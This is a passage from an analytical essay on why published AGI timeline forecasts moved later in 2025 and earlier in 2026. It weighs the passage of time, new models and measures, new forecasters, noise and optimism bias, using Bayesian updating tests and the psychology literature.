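| January 2026 | June 2032 | November 2033 | 17 months later |
| 26 July 2026 | September 2033 | October 2032 | 11 months earlier |
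| 26 October 2026 | April 2034 | November 2030 | 41 months earlier |

On these assumptions, the passage of time alone accounts for 26 of the 43 months by which the median moved between February 2025 and January 2026. That is probably an overestimate, because the users probably thought AGI was less likely to arrive in the next few months than a year later, and more likely in 2031 than in 2037. If the true effect was half as large, it accounts for 13 months.

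By the same calculation, the crowd was considerably more optimistic about AI progress in October 2026 than in February 2025, before the lengthening, even though its median had only returned to within seven months of the earlier date. Twenty months had passed without AGI, which alone would have moved the median to April 2034, or to April 2032 if the effect was half as large.

The passage of time explains less of Kokotajlo's move. Suppose, generously, that in January 2025 he gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving that year, and only a 10% chance of arriving in the year after his median date. Once 2025 passed without AGI, his new median would be the date by which he had previously given AGI a 60% chance of arriving, one year after his old median. The other two and a half years of the move need another explanation.

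The probability of arrival by a fixed date also falls as time passes without it. In the first eight months of 2025, Greenblatt lowered his chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. If two of the original 25 points were for arrival during those eight months, removing that possibility would leave 23 ÷ 98 = 23.5%, so the passage of time would explain only 1.5 points of the ten-point drop.

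Since the passing of time can only make these forecasts later, it can't explain any of the moves towards earlier dates in 2026.

### New models, new tests and new people

The AI Futures Project has already largely separated the effect of changing its model from the effect of news. It traced only 0.6 years of the shift in its December 2025 model directly to the performance of AI systems. Two readers who commented on the project's announcement disagreed about the new dates. One had lost some trust in the forecasters because going from 2027 to 2031 doubled the time between 2023, when the current AI boom began, and automated coding. The other, a physician, approved of changing a forecast when the structure of the model improves, even without new data, and said that good models of medical risk develop the same way.

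The physician is right that a better model is a good reason to change a date. The authors had given 2027 only as the most likely year, but the other reader's reaction is still reasonable, because if one correction to a model can move its forecast by several years, the next might too.

A forecast can also shift because the measure behind it has changed. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to its time-horizon measure and removed some flawed ones. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives the old growth rate as about 3.3-fold a year, based on one doubling every seven months, and its headline gives the new rate as tenfold. The AI Futures Project adopted the new measure in April, so part of the drop in its estimated doubling time came from this change.

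Small changes in the estimated doubling time have large effects on forecast dates. Greenblatt thought in 2025 that AI needed between eight and nine more doublings to do month-long tasks reliably. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that each doubling takes 5.5 months, which means 8.5 doublings would take 47 months. Kokotajlo's April estimate was four months, which reduces the total to 34, so a doubling time six weeks shorter brings the date forward by more than a year. A large change in an AGI date can therefore be a sensible response to a fairly small piece of evidence, but it can equally come from a small error.

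New forecasters are harder to rule out as the cause of a shift on Metaculus. Between February and August 2025, 242 people joined the 1,499 already forecasting on the strong question. As a simplification, treat the crowd's median as the middle person's answer, and suppose that every newcomer gave a later date than anyone in the original group. The median would then be the 871st earliest answer, and about 42% of the original group had already given later dates than that. Newcomers alone could not have moved the median any further. Without the individual answers, nobody can convert this limit into years.

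That summer, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt each moved their own forecasts to later dates, and new participants can't explain a change in one person's forecast. Newcomers are therefore unlikely to be the only reason the Metaculus forecast moved later.

### How much should a rational forecaster move?

Mood is the hardest explanation to test, because people can disagree for years about how much a piece of news should have mattered. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, found a test that avoids this dispute. It applies to any forecaster who gives a probability p that something will happen, and it uses two quantities:

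- movement, the sum of the squared changes in p
- uncertainty, p × (1 − p), which is greatest when p is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain

For a perfectly rational forecaster (a Bayesian, who revises every probability exactly as the rules of probability require), the expected movement in beliefs provably equals the expected fall in uncertainty. People who keep changing their minds should therefore become more certain on average.

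Augenblick and Rabin (2019), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates this with two coin tosses. Someone who wants to know whether both coins will land heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The possible outcomes are equally likely:

| Tosses | Probability of two heads after each toss | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
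| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty, which always falls to zero by the end.

The proof is short. If the forecaster moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

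A rational forecaster's current probability, p, must equal the average value they expect for their next probability, q. If they expected to have a higher probability tomorrow, they should raise it today. The right-hand side therefore averages zero at every step.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, lowers it to 15% in the autumn, and returns to 25% in the spring. The movement is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, but the uncertainty is 0.1875 at both the start and the end. The forecast has changed twice and the forecaster is no more certain than before, which is what a swing in mood would produce.

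It could also come from a rational forecaster who received bad news and then good news. The theorem is about averages, and individual cases can be far from them. The person who saw heads and then tails moved much more than average without making any mistake. Augenblick and Rabin also calculate how much movement would be suspicious in a single case. By one of their formulas, a rational forecaster who starts at 25% has at most a 5% chance of moving by more than about 2.35 in total. Each ten-point change adds 0.01, so reaching that limit would take about 235 of them, far more revisions than any AGI forecaster has published.

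Most AGI forecasts are also recorded as dates, which are even harder to test. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values, however much they swing, could come from a rational forecaster if the forecaster's uncertainty is unknown. The same difficulty applies to medians. When a reader asked whether another year of data should reduce the uncertainty in the new model, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average. But the uncertainty could grow if timelines turned out to look longer, because it would be spread over more years.

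The middle half of the distribution of Metaculus users' AGI forecasts widened from 11.5 years in February 2025 to almost 17 in October. A year later it had narrowed to less than nine.

These widths allow a rough version of the test. For numerical forecasts, Augenblick and Rabin compare squared movements with the fall in variance, a measure of spread. If the median is used as the expected date and the distribution is treated as a bell curve, the crowd's squared moves between February 2025 and October 2026 add up to about 11 squared years, while the variance fell by about 32, so there is no sign of excessive movement. But a check ending in October 2025 would have shown a lot of it, because the variance had doubled by then. The result for one series depends too much on when the series ends.

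A fair test would pool many forecasters and questions. Augenblick and Rabin did this with more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified, and people whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. In a large sports-betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were almost equal once the researchers had removed very short-lived price changes. AGI forecasters are probably more like the geopolitical forecasters than like a betting market, so some excess movement would be normal.

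One sudden jump can be more revealing than a series of small changes. A rational forecaster who gives something a 5% chance should end up certain of it no more than 5% of the time. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it felt "somewhat more confident" in its forecasts. Less than three months later, METR's report implied a speed-up from AI that the project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. METR's estimate is uncertain, so nobody has gone from 4% to certainty. Still, if METR is right, the speed-up is better evidence of a faulty forecast than any of the lengthenings in 2025.

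### The case for noise

Measured AI progress didn't slow down while the forecasts were moving later. The Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about 15 points a year. In December 2025, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* compared the best models METR had tested at the end of each year. The time horizon rose from 41 minutes for OpenAI's o1 to two hours and 53 minutes for its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That was a 4.2-fold increase in about a year, compared with 3.3-fold a year in METR's original trend. In Transformer's view, the gap between what was happening in AI and what people were paying attention to had never been wider. The biggest improvements were in coding agents, which most people, including journalists and politicians, never used.

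The timing looks worse given METR's later finding, reported by The Indian Express, that the acceleration at Anthropic began in October 2025. Metaculus users moved their median forecast later by another five months between the end of that month and January.

Forecasters may also have overreacted to weak evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. In the autumn of 2025, forecasters saw a steady supply of weak evidence, including podcast interviews, complaints about GPT-5 and surveys of corporate pilots. If they reacted slightly too much to each item, and most of the items pointed the same way, their dates would have moved much too far.

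Wiblin says the mood about AI has swung wildly since 2021, "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". The new dates were also short-lived. Three months after publishing their forecasts for the Automated Coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved them about a year and a half earlier, and by July Metaculus users had moved their median 13 months earlier.

Zvi thought many of the November 2026 revisions were overdue, but he also worries that some people went too far. He thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, while Lifland moved his median for that milestone from around 2030 to 2027.

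### The case for a real change

Anyone who, like Greenblatt, had thought AI progress might speed up sharply had good reason to move their forecast later when progress stayed steady in 2025, even if they accepted every measurement of that progress.

Most of the evidence that brought the dates forward again didn't exist yet. In December 2025, programmers discovered how useful the new coding agents were. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and METR published its report in November. METR's estimate of the acceleration depends partly on unreleased models that Anthropic trained in the second half of 2026. Infobae reports that adding the newest of them raised the estimate from 1.7 to about 1.9.

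The individual forecasters also gave reasons that others could check. titotal's corrections to the first *AI 2027* model were right regardless of the mood, and a forecaster who ignored them would have been less rational than one who changed their forecast in response.

The argument that a changed forecast is just noise is therefore strongest for forecasters who gave no reasons, mostly the Metaculus crowd. It is weak for Greenblatt, who explained what he had expected and how the year differed from that.

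### A verdict on each lengthening

| Lengthening | Size | What happened next | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI, February 2021 to spring 2022 | About 6 years | Reversed within months | Noise or new forecasters |
| Kokotajlo, February 2025 | 1 year | Moved later again in August | A new argument about benchmarks |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 10 points less by the start of 2029 | Median about two years earlier by April 2026 | News about AI |
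| Lifland, April 2025 to January 2026 | About 3½ years | About 1½ years earlier by April 2026 | Corrections to a model |
| Kokotajlo, August 2025 to January 2026 | From 2028 to December 2030 | About 1½ years earlier by April 2026 | A new model, with some news about AI |
| Metaculus, general AI, February 2025 to January 2026 | 43 months | Almost fully reversed by October 2026 | Time passing, some news, and probably mood |

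The passage of time can account for only a small part of the six-year move in 2021. In February of that year, the crowd gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 75% chance by 2059. Spreading the probability evenly, as before, gives an effect of less than two years by spring 2022. No one has identified news that would explain the rest, and at least one observer thought the news of 2021 made earlier dates more likely. The median then fell from 2042 to 2028 in about half a year. The question may have attracted different people, but there is no evidence that the crowd had learned something that made AGI look that much further away.

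The passage of time can't explain Kokotajlo's change in February 2025, because his forecast was still 2027 the month before. He was responding to an argument about what benchmarks leave out. The argument contained little new information about AI, but a good argument can rationally change a forecast by showing people implications of what they already know that they had missed.

In December, the AI Futures Project was justified in moving its forecast later, but the size of the change depended on uncertain judgements about the model's inputs. The April update kept the corrected model and changed some of its inputs, partly because of new data, so it doesn't show that the corrections were wrong.

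The 2025 move on Metaculus has several causes. The passage of time could explain 13 to 26 of the 43 months, leaving 17 to 30. Hopes for an acceleration that didn't come can explain some of the rest, although few users can have expected AGI within two years. The benchmarks were on or above their trends and most users gave no reasons, so mood likely caused part of what remains. Nobody can separate the effect of mood from that of new forecasters without following the same users through the year.

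### Why moving back doesn't prove a mistake

Forecasters who returned to their earlier dates may still have been right to leave them, because a forecast has to be judged by what the forecaster could have known at the time. Similarly, someone estimating the chance that two coin tosses both land heads should raise it from 25% to 50% after seeing heads on the first toss, even if the second turns out to be tails.

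Both of Greenblatt's revisions can be right, because he could not have known in August 2025 how fast time horizons would grow in 2026. When they grew faster than his central estimate, he moved his median earlier, as he should have.

A return is more suspicious if the forecaster expected it. A rational forecaster can think the next revision will probably be towards an earlier date, but only if there is a smaller chance of a bigger move the other way. When Kokotajlo chose his cautious date in December 2025, he expected his next revision to be earlier, so he could probably have made some of his April move then.

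## Do forecasters treat disappointments and breakthroughs alike?

The published forecasts don't show whether people weigh disappointing AI news as heavily as impressive news. Metaculus users seem to have changed their date more after OpenAI's o3 and Claude Mythos than after GPT-5, but an unbiased forecaster could have done the same. Bias is easier to detect in how forecasters treat months without major AI news, and in whether they explain away only one kind of news.

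### How much a quiet quarter should count

*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, sets out the rule that a rational forecaster's next probability must on average equal the present one. A small chance of strong evidence in one direction must therefore be balanced by a large chance of weak evidence in the other. So if a breakthrough would shorten a forecaster's timeline, a period without one must lengthen it.

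Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to short timelines. If timelines are short, they think each quarter has a 30% chance of bringing a breakthrough, and if timelines are long, a 5% chance. For the coming quarter, that gives:

- short timelines and a breakthrough: 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12
- long timelines and a breakthrough: 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03

The total chance of a breakthrough is 15%. If one comes, the forecaster's belief in short timelines should rise to 0.12 ÷ 0.15 = 80%. If none comes, it should fall to (0.4 × 0.70) ÷ 0.85 = 32.9%. The average is still where it started:

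(0.15 × 80%) + (0.85 × 32.9%) = 40%

Both updates are correct, even though the breakthrough moves the forecast by 40 percentage points and the quiet quarter moves it by only seven. This forecaster should expect to lengthen their timeline in most quarters and occasionally shorten it a lot. Nearly six quiet quarters would cancel out one breakthrough.

Over four quiet quarters, the small steps lower the probability of short timelines to 16%, so someone who ignored them and stayed at 40% would be badly wrong. That forecaster would also expect their own forecast to average 46% after the next quarter (0.15 × 80% + 0.85 × 40%), so it drifts upwards for no reason. Even if timelines are long, there is a 64% chance of at least one breakthrough in five years, which would leave them at 80% or higher. Someone who dismisses every breakthrough as hype makes the opposite mistake, and their forecast drifts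 down by six points a quarter.

Like confident believers in pretraining, forecasters who thought a breakthrough was likely should move more after a disappointment than after a success. If the chance of a breakthrough in a given quarter were 80% with short timelines and 40% with long ones, a forecaster who started with a 40% probability of short timelines would raise it to 57% after a breakthrough but cut it to 18% after a quiet quarter.

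Lifland's record before 2025 doesn't fit the pattern of many small lengthenings. Between 2021 and April 2025 he moved his AGI median earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of five shortenings in a row would have been 1 in 32. This suggests he reacted too little to each round of good news. The evidence is limited, because medians don't follow the averaging rule exactly and he may not have recorded small lengthenings.

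### Moves a forecaster can see coming

It is tempting to conclude that a rational forecaster can never guess which way their next revision will go. Joe Carlsmith, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, explains why this is wrong in an essay about the danger of AI rather than its arrival date. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They give AI catastrophe a 50% chance if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't, so their overall figure is

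(0.8 × 50%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 42%.

This person can be 80% sure that their estimate is about to rise to 50%. They still can't raise it in advance, because of the smaller chance that it will fall to 10%.

Carlsmith worries that people estimate the risk without really imagining the impressive model. Before the release, someone might guess that even a scary-smart GPT-6 would mean only a 20% chance of catastrophe, which gives 18% overall. Then they try the model and jump to 50%, although it is exactly as good as they expected. Carlsmith made this kind of mistake himself in 2021, when he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of advanced AI by then at 65%. Those figures implied a risk of only about 8% if advanced AI arrived. He soon realised that he would be far more frightened than that with such a system in front of him, and he more than doubled his 5% estimate.

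The same thing may have happened to timelines when people tried the coding agents of late 2025. Anyone who trusted the benchmark trend had reason to expect useful agents eventually. Someone who shortened their timeline sharply after trying one either had expected them later or hadn't taken the trend seriously.

The later forecast may still be right. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self more, who will have seen more evidence, but he makes an exception for known biases. For example, someone afraid of flying will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand.

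A forecaster's probability also can't have more than a 50% chance of ever doubling, or more than a 10% chance of ever rising tenfold. Otherwise the average of the future forecasts would be higher than the present one. A sceptic who gives AGI by 2030 a 2% chance is therefore claiming to be at least 90% sure of never reaching 20%. A reader of Carlsmith's essay applied similar reasoning to people whose forecasts keep swinging. Someone at 20% should see less than a 0.5% chance of going up to 30% and back down ten times.

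Carlsmith thinks people should generally expect new evidence to move them towards what they already believe. A sceptic about AGI, for example, should expect to become more sceptical, and a long series of moves the other way is a warning sign. He allows for exceptions, and illustrates one with a boat on a river.

The people in the boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that going over it would kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign after one mile that says so. They therefore expect, with 80% probability, to see no sign, which would raise their risk to 10%.

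Someone who expects a chip shortage to slow AI after 2030 is in a similar position. Until then, continued progress may keep moving their date earlier, because nothing has yet tested their main reason for a late one. They can shorten their timeline several times without being biased. But the size of the moves still matters, since the people in the boat have no reason to jump from 8% to 50% when they fail to see the sign.

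Carlsmith contrasts these legitimate cases with a remark he overheard in 2018 from someone worried about AI: "I will accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort." A forecaster with that policy can become more worried whenever something happens, but never less worried when nothing does. Forecasters make the same mistake with timelines if they count every impressive model as evidence for early AGI and dismiss every weak one, or the reverse.

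### Welcome and unwelcome news in the laboratory

Some psychologists think people generally respond more to news they like. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked 19 people in a brain scanner to estimate their chances of suffering 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each answer, participants saw the average risk for people like them. They later estimated all the risks again. In the paper's example, two people learn that the average risk of cancer is 30%. The one who guessed 40% drops to 31%, while the one who guessed 10% rises only to 14%.

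Fifteen of the 19 participants made larger revisions after good news. The size of the original error also predicted the size of the revision more than twice as strongly after good news (0.72) as after bad news (0.33). Participants remembered the good and bad figures equally well, so forgetting the bad news doesn't explain the difference.

In *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011), Eil and Rao gave people feedback on their intelligence and beauty. After good news, participants revised their beliefs roughly as the rules of probability require. After bad news, they revised much less predictably, without reflecting the strength of the evidence, and became reluctant to learn more. In a neutral version, the direction of the news made no difference. Mobius and Niederle found a similar preference for positive feedback, though their participants reacted too little to both kinds. The bias was much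 weaker when participants' self-image wasn't at stake.

Critics dispute the findings about misfortunes. Shah, Harris and colleagues argue in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that the pattern is a statistical artifact. They found no optimistic bias in five experiments of their own, and they think nobody has yet devised a reliable test for one.

One possible source of error is that most misfortunes are rare. If the average risk is 30%, a guess can be up to 70 points too high but at most 30 points too low. Someone who always corrects half of their error would move by up to 35 points after good news but at most 15 after bad news. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* points out that, if Shah and colleagues are right, people should look pessimistic when they judge rare pleasant events, which is what the team reported.

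Garrett and Sharot (2017) defend the original result in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*. They agree that a list of mostly rare events can create a false bias, but say that earlier experiments had avoided or corrected for this. They also object that Shah and colleagues made up the frequencies of their pleasant events, which included going to a friend's birthday party. Using a more balanced list of everyday events and frequencies from a survey, Garrett and Sharot found an optimistic bias for both pleasant and unpleasant events.

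Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported lopsided revisions even for neutral events, which would mean that optimism wasn't the cause. Garrett and Sharot (2023) couldn't replicate this. Kozakiewicz, an economist reviewing the experiments, calls the evidence inconclusive.

Even if the bias is real, it may not apply to AGI forecasts. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk and Population Base Rates?*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) found it robust only when people judged their own risks. When people judged risks to the population, their prior beliefs could explain the difference in how they responded to good and bad news. Forecasting the date of AGI is more like judging a risk to the population.

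It is also hard to say which news a forecaster would welcome. A safety researcher may dread early AGI but have a reputation that depends on having predicted it. For a company leader who is raising money, a breakthrough is good news in almost every way. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect all forecasters to be biased in the same direction.

### Believers after GPT-5

Greenblatt's revision in August 2025 is the clearest case of a forecaster with fairly short timelines accepting bad news. He cut his probability of very early automation by ten percentage points, even though the year's progress had been slightly above the trend. He also wrote in his post for Redwood Research that pretraining seemed to be giving weaker returns than before, and that reinforcement learning hadn't been growing for long enough to be sure it would keep working.

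One reader asked whether he was overreacting to a single model. OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest possible model, put pressure on Anthropic's prices, or avoid alarming the public while it developed something better.

The first two suggestions are reasonable, and GPT-5's low price supports them. Forecasters could use the third to excuse any weak release, but an excuse like this should only reduce the effect of a disappointment. In the earlier example, suppose companies hide half of their breakthroughs whether timelines are short or long. A quarter with no visible breakthrough then lowers the forecast from 40% to 37% instead of 33%. Such a quarter would have no effect only if companies hid all their breakthroughs, and then no public breakthroughs would shorten anyone's timeline either.

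Another reader complained that Greenblatt relied too much on benchmarks that cover only a narrow part of software engineering. That objection is fairer in one respect, because it would give less weight to good results as well as bad ones.

### Sceptics after the coding agents

Sceptics have published fewer numbers to check. Karpathy reversed his opinion of coding agents within two months, but he didn't give a new AGI date. Patel decided that jobs must require more than he had realised, because models had become so capable without being able to do them. That was reasonable, but if he treats every new ability as proof that the missing ones matter more, no breakthrough could shorten his timeline. He also judged AI by its revenue, however, which could provide evidence against his view.

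Marcus is a possible test case. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Marcus had treated GPT-5 as evidence that scaling had failed, so to be consistent he should treat these solutions as evidence against that view. His remarks about GPT-5 and Schmidt's forecast alone don't show whether he has.

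Todd, who was never a sceptic, also underestimated this progress. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving, by the end of 2027, a problem like the one it may have solved in September 2026. He attributes some of his other errors to how he read benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Someone who makes that mistake will unintentionally dismiss the early signs of a breakthrough and then be shocked by the later scores.

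Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest survey treats two misses differently. The forecasters had overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by seven points. The reviewer thought their arguments had been broadly right, suggested that the miss might be chance, and advised them not to change their views much. When he discussed the Cybench score, which they had underestimated by 20 points, he looked for mistakes in their reasoning, such as failing to extend existing trends. The second miss was almost three times as large and deserved more explanation, so the difference in treatment need not show a bias towards fast progress.

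### What the dates show after each release

The Metaculus dates for general AI allow a rough comparison of how the crowd responded to four pieces of news:

| News | Starting median | Later median | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 | July 2032 (probably 2024) | April 2030 (22 February 2025) | 27 months earlier |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | July 2032 (9 August) | June 2033 (30 October) | 11 months later |
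| Coding agents, late 2025 | June 2033 (30 October) | November 2033 (January 2026) | 5 months later |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | November 2033 (January) | October 2032 (26 July) | 13 months earlier |

The crowd seems to have responded strongly to o3 and not at all to the coding agents, at least by January. But the GPT-5 row starts two days after the model's release, so it misses the crowd's first reactions. The periods also last weeks or months and include plenty of other news. The passage of time without AGI could account for up to seven months of the 11-month shift after GPT-5 and all of the five-month shift after the coding agents. The starting median in the o3 row may come from a copy made long before OpenAI announced that model.

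None of these records settles whether forecasters are biased. To find out, researchers would need the same people's forecasts just before and just after many releases. They would also need to know how good each person expected each model to be, to tell a proper response to a surprise from an overreaction. The excess-movement test can detect whether forecasters change their minds too much, but not whether good or bad news was responsible.

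### Deciding in advance

A forecaster can guard against bias by writing down, before a release, how they will respond to each possible result. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance and decides to judge the next major model by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Result by an agreed deadline | Chance | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 points above the trend | 20% | 35% |
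| Within 3 points of the trend | 60% | 18% |
| More than 3 points below it, or no release | 20% | 11% |

The average is (0.2 × 35%) + (0.6 × 18%) + (0.2 × 11%) = 20%, which matches today's forecast, so the plan is consistent. If the forecaster had planned to rise to 35% after a strong result and stay at 20% otherwise, the average would have been 23%, and the plan would have been biased before the model came out. To remove the bias, the forecaster would have to raise today's forecast or plan to lower it after some of the other results.

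The last row includes the case where no model appears, because forecasters easily overlook an absence of news. Forecasters also have to name the measure beforehand. Otherwise they could cite either GPT-5's weak gain on graduate-level science or its large gain on telecom customer service, whichever suited them.

Greenblatt did part of this in August 2025, when he predicted how fast time horizons would grow and estimated that AI would reach a 50% horizon of two weeks around the start of 2028. But he didn't say how far he would move his date if growth was faster, so nobody can check whether he later revised it by the right amount. His account of 2025 is an even weaker test, because he already knew that AI had fallen short of an eight-hour horizon when he described it in the post as what very fast progress might have looked like.

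A rule can also be wrong. Carlsmith warns against defending an old estimate just to look consistent, and says it was better to admit when he had simply been mistaken. No rule about model releases would have covered the programming error that titotal found in the first *AI 2027* model, but Lifland was right to correct it. A forecaster who breaks their own rule should record why, and ask whether they would have accepted the same reason if the news had gone the other way. The excuses for GPT-5 would be more convincing from someone who had written them down before its release on 7 August 2025.
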